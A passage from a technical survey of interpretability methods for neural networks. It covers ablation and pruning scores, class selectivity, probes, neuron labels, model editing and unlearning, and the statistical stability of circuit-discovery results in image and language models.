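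Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in known ways and checked whether SHAP could pick out the features whose activation had changed. When they added a phrase with a sentiment word, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79.2% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the rate fell to 52.0%, barely better than chance, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that deletion spreads small changes over many features. Alternatively, the features for the deleted word may no longer be active in the edited sentence, which would leave SHAP little to attribute to them.

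### Pruning by measured effect

Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, used exact interventions to prune image networks. They cut a unit's outgoing connections and calculate

ξ = average over images of (p* − p) / p

where p is the probability of the correct class before the cut and p* is the probability after it. A negative ξ means that the unit helps. A paired t-test for each class then checks whether the change is statistically significant at the 5% level. A unit is critical if at least one class shows a significant change and ξ is negative, detrimental if at least one does and ξ is positive, and neutral if none does.

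If the tests are independent, a unit with no real effect has up to a 40% chance of a significant result in at least one of ten classes. Bauvin and colleagues accept such false positives because they would rather keep a useless unit than lose one that matters to a single class.

C-SWAP works backwards from the output layer and removes each unit as soon as it tests as neutral or detrimental. It therefore measures each unit in the network left after the earlier removals. With y = max(D, E), it would remove D and then keep E, while a ranking computed once in the intact network could lead to deleting both.

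Bauvin and colleagues removed parameters without retraining the networks, and compared methods by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of parameters removed. They used one network trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | Vision transformer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.0 | 30.8 | 19.8 | 34.2 | 27.4 |
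| Weight magnitude | 26.0 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 40.1 | 29.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 65.5 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 44.0 | 39.9 |
| Internal influence | 55.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Causal effect, ranked once | 49.5 | 42.3 | 28.7 | 38.5 | 39.7 |
| C-SWAP | 72.1 | 80.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 67.5 |

Internal influence, which averages gradients at a hidden layer, tied for the best average among the rivals. When units were ranked only once, causal effects did no better than the gradient methods on average, so most of C-SWAP's advantage comes from measuring effects again as the network shrinks. Repeated measurement alone wasn't enough, since a method that also pruned step by step, but with a different score and a fixed threshold, averaged only 33.6. Nobody has tested integrated gradients with C-SWAP's schedule, so the comparison doesn't show whether exact effects are the better score.

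Integrated gradients also did worse than random pruning on ResNet-50, so their success in language models doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere.

On one graphics card, C-SWAP took about two minutes for the 2,880 units of ResNet-18, nearly eight hours for the 19,008 of ResNet-50, and almost 35 hours for the 46,080 of the vision transformer.

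## Causal scores against measures of what a unit represents

A causal-effect score shows whether a network's output depends on a unit. Researchers often also want to know what the unit responds to, such as dogs, snow or a particular class of picture. A unit can rank high on one measure and low on the other. Unit A of the invented network responds to nothing in the input, yet zeroing it lowers the output. Unit P, in the comparison of low-compute scores, correlated perfectly with the output but had no effect on it.

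### Selectivity, probes and concept labels

Class selectivity compares a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most with its average on all the other classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, define it as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, for a unit with the same average activation on every class, to 1, for a unit that is active on only one class. A unit that averages 3 on zebras and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and so does a unit that averages 0.003 and 0.001, because the index ignores the overall size of the activations.

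A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a class or concept from a weighted sum of activations. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain information about that class or concept in an easily readable form, but later layers may not use it.

A concept label names the visual concept that best matches a unit's activity. Bau and colleagues marked the image positions where a unit's activation was in its top 1%. They also marked the positions where a separate vision model detected a given concept, such as "tree", and calculated the overlap of the two sets (their Jaccard index). They labelled each unit with the best match among 1,825 concepts. The best match can still be loose. The unit they labelled "airplane" had an overlap of only 9.0%, although a threshold on its activation separated ImageNet's airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy (guessing gives 50%).

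### Selective units and overall performance

If selective units contributed most to a network's performance, removing them should reduce performance the most. Morcos and colleagues tested this in a small fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set one unit or filter at a time to zero and measured the change in the loss on test images.

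Selectivity predicted the damage poorly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 for the digits network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, so the more selective filters in the CIFAR-10 network tended to matter less. Removing selective filters from the ImageNet network did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Replacing selectivity with mutual information, which also detects units that carry information about several classes, gave similar results. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying networks through their most selective units "may be misleading".

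In the convolutional networks, selectivity increased with depth, while removing units from early layers did more damage. Pooling the layers would therefore produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they found that most of the negative relationship came from the early layers and that the later ones showed no relationship, so there is still no sign that selective units matter more.

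### Effects on single classes

A unit that matters to only one of hundreds of classes can hardly affect average accuracy, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured the loss of accuracy for each class in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They used two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

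Removing one AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered accuracy over all scenes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Together, those two losses lower the overall average by only about 0.1 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, and the largest loss was 50 points.

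Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units does less damage to overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal affected the class that depended on it most. The two studies don't conflict, because they used different outcome measures.

The largest of 365 losses will look large partly by chance, particularly with only 200 test images per class. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer's activations at random, zeroed one coordinate, and rotated back, which removes a random mixture of units. The largest class loss was smaller than when they removed a single unit. They also trained a classifier on the units of three networks to predict which class a unit would affect most, then tested it on two other networks. It was right 38.1% of the time using selectivity and 38.7% using concept labels, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among 365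 classes.

Bau and colleagues repeated their ski-resort experiment for every scene class. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, close to the 50% expected by chance. Removing the other 492 units in the layer lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. The units that ranked among the top four for many classes also matched their concept labels better than units that mattered to one class or none. This makes sense for a unit such as a snow detector, which can help to recognise several kinds of scene and would therefore have low class selectivity despite its clear label.

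Their removal of tree units from an image-generating network tests labels more directly, because they chose the units by how much these overlapped with trees and not by the effect of removing them. More than half of the tree pixels disappeared, so the network had used the units labelled for trees to draw trees. Labelling can also miss other units with the same function. For example, one unit was usually more active when the network drew a large window, but the network drew many large windows without it.

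### Does a network need selective units?

Ablation shows what a trained network depends on, but the network might have performed just as well if it had learned to work differently. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this point about earlier studies that tested class selectivity by removing single units. It adds that redundancy between units can make the results of such studies misleading.

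Leavitt and Morcos instead changed the training by adding a loss term that penalised selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results show that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity does matter during the first epochs (passes through the training data). The bed unit's effect is still real, because the network to be pruned or edited is the one that contains the unit.

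### Probes and ablation

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probes with ablation in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, all trained on ImageNet. They removed units in groups, since removing one at a time often has little effect. For a given class, they sorted each layer's units by two quantities:

- selectivity, here the difference between the unit's average activation on the class and on other classes
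- magnitude, the unit's average activation on all images

This gave a grid of 16 equal-sized groups of units. They trained a probe on each group to recognise the class, then set the whole group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of its 1,000 possible answers. They tested 50 classes in AlexNet and eight in each of the other networks.

Probes did well on groups that responded much more to the class than to other classes, and also on groups that responded much less to it. Ablation, however, caused the largest losses when it removed the group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active. In one AlexNet layer, "bookcase" dropped nearly 300 places when that group was removed, while "junco", a kind of bird, never fell by more than 60. In ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2, some other groups also mattered. Removing the groups that responded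 less to the class had no effect on recognising it.

The way the damage was measured partly explains that last result. Hayne and colleagues measured it only on images of the chosen class, where these units are relatively inactive, so zeroing them changes little. A probe is trained on images of other classes as well, where the same units are active and help to rule the class out. Magnitude raises a similar problem, because zeroing a very active unit is a larger intervention than zeroing a less active one. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation and measuring the damage on all classes would show how much of the mismatch remains.

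Nearly all of these experiments used convolutional networks, most of them designed before 2019. Evidence from transformers often concerns larger components. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied the 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B, a language model. They trained a probe on each head to tell truthful answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They tried to make the model more truthful by shifting those heads' outputs from the average for false answers towards the average for true ones. This worked much better than shifting 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ over 16 random sets).

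But the probe and the shift both come from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe also gets a poorly estimated shift. When Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often worked as well as those chosen by probe accuracy, and about as well as editing every head. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these matched the full edit on their own, and none of the five had an accurate probe. Wang and Veitch measured how well each head can steer the model, which is different from how much the model normally depends on it, but their results show that probe accuracy is a poor guide to which heads can control the behaviour.

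### How much a neuron's top examples explain

People often label a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, asked how much of a neuron's causal effect those inputs account for. They zeroed each channel of a ResNet-50 in turn and measured its impact on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images:

impact = ½ · (accuracy gained + loss avoided by having the neuron)

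Both terms are fractions of the network's total over all images. They then sorted the images by the neuron's average activation and calculated

top impact(β) = Σ |impact| over the top share β of images / Σ |impact| over all images

If every image mattered equally, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of the effect.

| Images included, strongest first | First layer | Last group of layers | All neurons |
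|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 100 has about 7.6 times the effect of an average image, but 100 images are too few to account for much of the total effect. Some popular labelling methods use only the top 15 or top 100 images.

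Taking absolute values can make the effect look more spread out than it is. Suppose a neuron raises the result by 1 on each of its top ten images, and randomly raises or lowers it by 0.01 on each of 990 others. The top ten then account for only about half of the absolute total (10 out of 19.9), but nearly all of the net benefit. Some of the spread in the table could come from small fluctuations like these, which Oikarinen and Weng's figures don't separate from consistent effects.

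A label based on a neuron's top examples may or may not hold for its weaker activations. One neuron in the last group of layers responded to birds across most of its range, with different kinds of bird at different strengths. Another responded to snow and skiing when it was most active, and to dog-like animals at lower activations. A label from its top examples would miss the dogs, so removing this "snow neuron" could have an unexpected effect on how the network handles dogs.

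Oikarinen and Weng's solution is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted to its activations on all images. The description of the second neuron begins

2.78 · snowmobile + 2.60 · ski + 1.97 · sled + …

They tested each description by using it to predict the neuron's activation on new images, replacing the real activation with the prediction, and measuring how much of the network's performance this preserved. Their descriptions scored more than three times as high as earlier labels. Researchers can also replace neurons that have several roles with features learned by sparse autoencoders, but Mueller and colleagues found in *MIB* that these features were no better than neurons at locating the variables a model uses.

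### InterpScore

Since effects and labels answer different questions, one could measure both and combine them. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis, does this with InterpScore, the plain average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Selectivity (S):** how well the neuron's activation separates images of a concept from other images
- **Causal impact (C):** how far the network's final output vector moves, relative to its length, when the neuron is zeroed and when its activation is doubled. The two shifts are averaged and rescaled as 1 − e^(−shift)
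- **Robustness (R):** how little the neuron's average activation changes when noise, shuffling or an adversarial attack alters the image
- **Human consistency (H):** how often people recognise the concept in images that strongly activate the neuron, including artificial images made to activate it as much as possible

Bocini scored ten neurons in a convolutional version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Here are five of them.

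| Neuron | S | C | R | H | InterpScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.776 | 0.507 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 | 0.484 |
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 | 0.454 |
| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 0.361 |

The fashion-model neuron has the largest causal impact of the ten neurons but only the eighth-highest InterpScore, lower than that of the mushroom neuron, which has the smallest causal impact. Across all ten, the rank correlation between causal impact and InterpScore is only about 0.12.

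Equal weights don't give the four parts equal influence on the ranking, because some parts vary more than others. The standard deviation across neurons is about 0.26 for human consistency, 0.14 for robustness and 0.07 for causal impact. It is almost zero for selectivity, since Bocini picked neurons that were already highly selective. The thesis reports a correlation of 1.000 between the full score and the score without causal impact. The published values give about 0.97, but both figures mean that causal impact hardly affects the result.

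Bocini argues that the average of the other three parts predicts human recognition better than selectivity alone. The rank correlation with human recognition is 0.33, which could easily be due to chance with ten neurons (p = 0.347). Selectivity is also a weak baseline when it is nearly the same for every neuron.

A larger sample could fix these problems, but a high score on one property would still offset a low score on another in the average. A neuron with no causal effect could score 0.75, higher than any of the ten. Causal impact matters for deciding what to prune, while the other three scores help in naming the neuron. The four parts are more useful without the average, though Bocini recommends reporting both.

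### Does a high score show where to edit?

It seems natural to change a network's behaviour by editing the components that produce it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this idea on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They scored MLP layers, not single neurons, with Meng and colleagues' method of adding noise and restoring layers, five neighbouring layers at a time. They then used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer, and measured

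rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer.

The causal scores were poor predictors of how well ROME's edits worked. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between causal scores and rewrite scores was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the causal scores raised this to 94.8%.

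Those percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from its failure at that layer, which left little for the causal scores to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing setups and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left far more for the causal scores to explain, but they added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came from an artificial task that forced the model to give the right answer despite the noise, which closely matches how the scores were measured.

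Suppose y = F + G, where F is 5 and G is 0 on some input. Zeroing F lowers y by 5 and zeroing G does nothing, so ablation attributes all of y to F. But an editor who wants y to be 9 can raise F to 9 or raise G to 4. Hase and colleagues suggest that, similarly, editing a fact at one layer can override information stored at others. For the same reason, a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited component originally produced the behaviour, as Wang and Veitch also show with random heads.

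The causal score remains a good guide when the edit is the same intervention that the score measures. Shah and colleagues, for example, used COAR to edit models by ablating units whose scores predicted the desired effect. For other kinds of edit, it is safer to try several places and compare the results. Park and Jo (2026) did this in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, which studies models that fill in masked words in several steps instead of writing from left to right. Restoring activations and editing weights both worked best in the early-to-middle MLP layers, but the best ranges did not match exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by measuring the effects of the edits.

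Location may matter more when the aim is to remove knowledge permanently. In the example, setting G to −5 makes y zero, but F is still 5, and anyone who undoes the change to G gets the old answer back. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, looked for this problem in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They agree with Hase and colleagues that choosing components by their effect on the output often works no better than updating the whole model. They had more success editing the MLP layers that look a fact up, rather than the later components that turn it into an answer. These edits held up better when the researchers asked the question in multiple-choice form or retrained the model on some of the removed facts.

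To find those layers for facts about athletes, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict each athlete's sport and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For more varied facts, they measured each MLP layer's causal effect through the components that extract the answer. So a probe can help choose where to edit, and so can a causal score that measures the effect on an intermediate step instead of the final output.

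In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested methods for removing information from models in which its location was known. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Text about each group could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Existing removal methods mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. Applying a simple gradient-based method to the correct weights removed the details much more thoroughly, and the removal withstood those attacks.

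An ordinary model may not store a fact in such a well-defined set of weights, and the person editing it doesn't know in advance which weights those would be. Boglioni and colleagues also point out that treating the location found by one attribution method as the true one would be circular, because it would only test whether other methods agree with that method. Anyone removing knowledge from such a model can instead compare edits to the high-scoring components with equally well-optimised edits elsewhere, then try to recover the knowledge from each edited model.

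## How much the scores change with the data and the settings

A unit's score would change somewhat with a different sample of inputs, sentence pattern, replacement value or method of approximation. This is important to anyone who uses the scores to edit or prune a network, because they expect the chosen units to matter on inputs outside the sample.

### Scores as averages

A dataset-level score estimates a mean effect, and its precision depends on how much the effect varies from input to input. The coefficient of variation (CV) expresses that variation relative to the mean:

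CV = standard deviation of the effects / |mean effect|

With n independent inputs, the standard error is CV/√n as a fraction of the mean, so reducing it to 10% of the mean takes 100·CV² inputs. The last column of the table illustrates each CV with a unit that has the same effect on some inputs and none on the rest.

| CV | Inputs for a standard error of 10% | Share of inputs with an effect |
|---|---|---|
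| 0.5 | 25 | 80% |
| 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 225 | 31% |
| 3 | 900 | 10% |
| 9.9 | 9,900 | 1% |

The coefficient of variation (CV) is not useful for a unit whose mean effect is close to zero. If a unit raises the output by 1 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its CV is infinite. The standard error, measured on the output's scale, is still meaningful in that case.

Prompts that share a sentence template are rarely independent. If each template has m prompts, and the effects on two prompts from the same template have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 10 templates of 50 prompts each and a correlation of only 0.1, the 500 prompts carry about as much information as 85 independent ones. Adding templates then helps much more than adding prompts to the existing ones.

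### Telling units apart

Suppose two units have mean effects of 0.10 and 0.08, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a researcher scores them on separate samples of n inputs. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.1²/n + 0.1²/n) = 0.141/√n

The difference of 0.02 equals two standard errors when n is 200 inputs per unit. Even then, the measured difference will fall short of two standard errors about half of the time. With 400 inputs per unit, it will exceed two standard errors about 80% of the time.

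Researchers usually score both units on the same inputs, so they can subtract one effect from the other on each input and use the standard deviation of these differences. This makes the comparison more precise if the two effects are positively correlated across inputs. With a correlation of r, the comparison needs 200·(1 − r) inputs instead of 200, which is 100 for r = 0.5 and 20 for r = 0.9. But if one unit tends to matter where the other doesn't, r is negative and using the same inputs makes the comparison less precise, so it needs 300 inputs for r = −0.5.

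Comparing many units takes more data. Two equally important units will differ by at least two standard errors about 5% of the time, so comparing one unit with 1,000 equally important ones produces about 50 false differences on average. To keep the chance of even one false difference below 5%, the threshold must be about 4.1 standard errors, which takes about 820 inputs per unit in the unpaired example.

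The highest scores in a long list also tend to be too high. If 10,000 units have no effect and each score has a standard error of 0.01, the largest score will still be about 0.04. A researcher can avoid this by using one part of the data to choose the units and another to measure their effects.

### The bootstrap

There is no such simple formula for the uncertainty in a unit's rank, or in a set of selected units. The bootstrap covers these cases as well:

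1. Draw n inputs at random from the n in the dataset, putting each one back after drawing it. Some inputs will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the scores, the ranking and the selected set again.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.

The standard deviation of a unit's score across the repeats estimates its standard error, and the middle 95% of the repeats give an interval. The share of repeats in which a unit makes the top 100 shows how consistently it ranks there. A researcher who has saved every unit's effect on every input can do this without running the network again. If the prompts come from templates, step 1 should draw whole templates.

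*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies the same procedure to concept labels. It relabels a neuron on each resampled dataset and uses the results to give each candidate concept a probability.

Researchers often summarise the stability of a selected set of units by the average Jaccard index between pairs of repeats. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.8 share 89% of their members, and two with an index of 0.56 share 72%. The index expected by chance rises with the proportion of units selected, from about 0.005 for two random selections of 1% of the units to about 0.33 for two random selections of half the units.

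### How much edge scores vary

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues measured the stability of edge scores in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its chat version. They used three tasks, which were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and "greater-than". In the "greater-than" task, the model completes a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" so that the second year is later than the first.

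In GPT-2 small, the exact effects of ablating edges had a standard deviation of about half their mean, while gradient estimates of the same effects had a standard deviation larger than their mean. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the mean would therefore take about 25 inputs for exact effects and more than 100 for gradient estimates. The gradient method is still far quicker, because GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in this analysis and ablating each one on 25 inputs takes about 812,000 runs.

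They then selected circuits with EAP-IG, the edge version of integrated gradients, and changed the data in three ways. They resampled the dataset with the bootstrap, generated new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average overlap between circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
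| Greater-than, Llama chat | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama chat | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama chat | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The averages of 0.56 and 0.80 cover different sets of rows. The five rows with all three figures average 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The perfect overlap in the last GPT-2 row also means little, because that circuit had only one edge.

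These figures don't show that resampling changes a circuit more than paraphrasing does. Circuits found on bootstrap samples should vary about as much as circuits found on new samples of the same size, but here they varied far more. The circuits' accuracy also differed between the experiments. For indirect objects in Llama, the circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment and on 15% with new datasets. The study used both an existing dataset and a prompt generator for this task, so differences between the two may explain part of the gap.

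Many of the unstable circuits would also fail an ordinary faithfulness test. On the agreement task, the bootstrap circuits in the two Llama models disagreed with the full model on 75% to 80% of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely reporting stability under the bootstrap, and they tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the threshold for a stable circuit. This rule of thumb can't be equally strict for a circuit of one edge and a circuit of a thousand. A circuit that meets it can also still be wrong, since rankings can be almost perfectly stable with the wrong units at the top.

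### Changing the settings

Another experiment kept the data fixed and used seven combinations of settings on the chat version of Llama, varying the scoring method, the way of combining scores into one number per edge, and the replacement value. For each task, it compared the seven circuits with a typical one, the median circuit.

On the greater-than task, the lowest overlap with the median circuit was 0.09, for a version that combined the scores by taking their median instead of their sum. That circuit had 10 edges and the median circuit had 28, so the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36. They shared three edges. On the indirect-object task, the lowest overlap was 0.07, with one edge shared between circuits of nine and six edges. On the agreement task, the lowest overlap was 0.53.

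The circuits' accuracy hardly changed on the greater-than task. Six of the seven gave a different answer from the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so this measure is no basis for choosing among those six.

Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits from GPT-2 small while varying several settings at once. Of the 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in at least one circuit. About half of those 464 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and seven appeared in more than 70%. Those seven are the safest to interpret because their selection depends least on the researcher's choices.

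Changing some settings, such as switching from zero ablation to patching, changes which effect is being estimated, so different scores don't indicate instability. Other settings, such as the number of integration steps, affect only the approximation, and the scores should stop changing once there are enough steps. It helps to vary the two kinds of setting separately, because only disagreement between approximations of the same effect counts as error.

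### A steadier way to score edges

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes CEAP, a modified version of EAP-IG. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by its average slope along the path between two inputs, as if the activation changed at a constant rate. CEAP weights the slope at each step by how much the activation changes in that step, which gives the edge's conductance.

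Their example has two activations that contribute separately to the output while the input goes from 0 to 3.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the first activation | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Its slope | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change in the second activation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its slope | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

CEAP multiplies each change by its slope and adds up the results, which gives 2/3 for the first activation and 1 for the second. These are also the exact effects of patching them. EAP-IG gives 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 for the first and 3 × 1/3 = 1 for the second, so it ranks them in the wrong order. (The paper prints the EAP-IG scores as 10/3 and 3, which are three times too large but in the same order.)

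Wu and colleagues prove the general result that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each activation, conductance ranks the activations in the same order as exact patching, but EAP-IG may not. They call this property additive order preservation. The theorem doesn't apply when activations interact, as in the earlier example y = h₁·h₂, where the two units have equal patching effects but different conductances.

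The theorem also concerns only order and not variance, so the claim that CEAP is more stable rests on experiments. Wu and colleagues tested two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They drew four samples of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts per task, found a circuit using each sample, and calculated how much the circuits overlapped. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as those of EAP-IG, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

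Both methods used 200 steps along the path in these experiments. Other studies often use far fewer, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses five. CEAP's advantage may be different with so few steps, because each slope then represents a much longer stretch of the path.

Wu and colleagues also examined why faithfulness varies so much between prompts. On one agreement prompt, the faithfulness of a 31-edge circuit was 0.27 away from the ideal value of 1, while that of a larger circuit was about 80 away. Such extreme values occurred mostly on prompts where the full model hardly distinguished the clean input from the counterfactual one, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. Before division, the errors on these prompts tended to be smaller than on others. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over prompts before dividing, as in the original work on the indirect-object circuit.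 The same applies to unit scores expressed as a share of the total effect.

### Different sentences, different circuits

Circuits found with CEAP still vary between sentence templates. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 agreement prompts from many templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small. The templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

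These templates differ in grammar as well as wording. The next verb agrees with the first noun after "The books on the table" but with the second after "The books that the teacher". In one test, Wu and colleagues took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and used it on "The teachers the parent", where the next verb agrees with "parent". The full model gave the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones. With that circuit the difference was −0.22, so the wrong forms were more probable.

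The separation was less sharp in small models trained on Python code. Circuits from different templates overlapped by 0.21 to 0.45 on average, depending on the model and task. The circuits contained about 5% of the edges, so random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.03.

A prompt's content can matter as well as its grammar. On the greater-than task, the circuits changed gradually between prompts with different starting years instead of forming separate groups.

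Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express the task in countless ways. The results for code are less discouraging, because the circuits have much in common. But testing one template gives little basis for predicting how an edit will affect another.

### How this fits with the paraphrase result

Wu and colleagues found near-zero overlap between groups of templates when they compared circuits for single prompts. Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. Both results can hold because the average for a mixed dataset can include the edges for all of its templates. If the paraphrased dataset contains a similar mixture, its average will be similar too.

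Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that an average can hide such a mixture. They combined addition problems with a task about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The circuit from the combined dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

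A unit's average score can hide differences between templates. Suppose a unit has an effect of 0.2 on one template and none on another. Its average is 0.10 if the templates are equally common and 0.04 if the first makes up a fifth of the prompts. Collecting more prompts in the same proportions makes the average more precise, but it still won't match the unit's effect on either template.

The tasks also differed. Wu and colleagues report the sharp split on the agreement task, whose prompts Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. A paraphrase may also leave the grammar unchanged, while the agreement templates change it.

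Experiments with a separate dataset for each variant of a task give intermediate results. Rai and colleagues wrote variants that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, with 600 prompts for each, and tested 136 pairs. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. The median overlap between the two circuits was 0.54, 0.55 and 0.45 in these groups, so overlap alone hardly distinguishes pairs that transfer both ways from pairs that transfer one way. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for naming the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

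Some results for attention heads are more encouraging. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that two styles of prompting shared 73% of the heads it associates with a task. But a model can use the same head in different ways. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that one name-copying head in GPT-2 small receives different signals depending on the order of the two names. It also found different heads that carry similar signals in different templates, so a low overlap can exaggerate how much the computation has changed.

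### What this means for single neurons

The sample-size arithmetic and the bootstrap work for any unit. The values measured for edges may not hold for single neurons, because an edge carries the combined output of a whole head or MLP layer. A neuron that matters on only a few inputs will have a high CV, as the first table of this section shows.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani measured how often the same neurons are selected for different inputs. For each of 1,000 inputs per task, they selected the 10% of MLP neurons with the highest estimated effects. Neurons selected for at least half of the inputs made up a median of only 3.9% of the selection for one input. When they scored whole heads and MLP layers instead, the median was 88.6%.

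The neurons' average scores may still be precise. A neuron with the same effect on a third of the inputs and none on the rest has a coefficient of variation (CV) of 1.4, so its mean over 1,000 inputs has a standard error of 4.5%, but it still wouldn't count as recurring. Removing a task's recurring neurons lowered accuracy on that task by 29 percentage points more than removing the neurons for other tasks did. For heads and MLP layers, this difference was only 0.7 points, because many of them are needed for every task.

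The choice of method affects which neurons are selected, too. The sets that EAP-IG and RelP selected for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.16. Part of this disagreement may arise because the methods estimate different quantities. RelP takes gradients at the counterfactual input, while EAP-IG averages them along the path between the original and counterfactual inputs.

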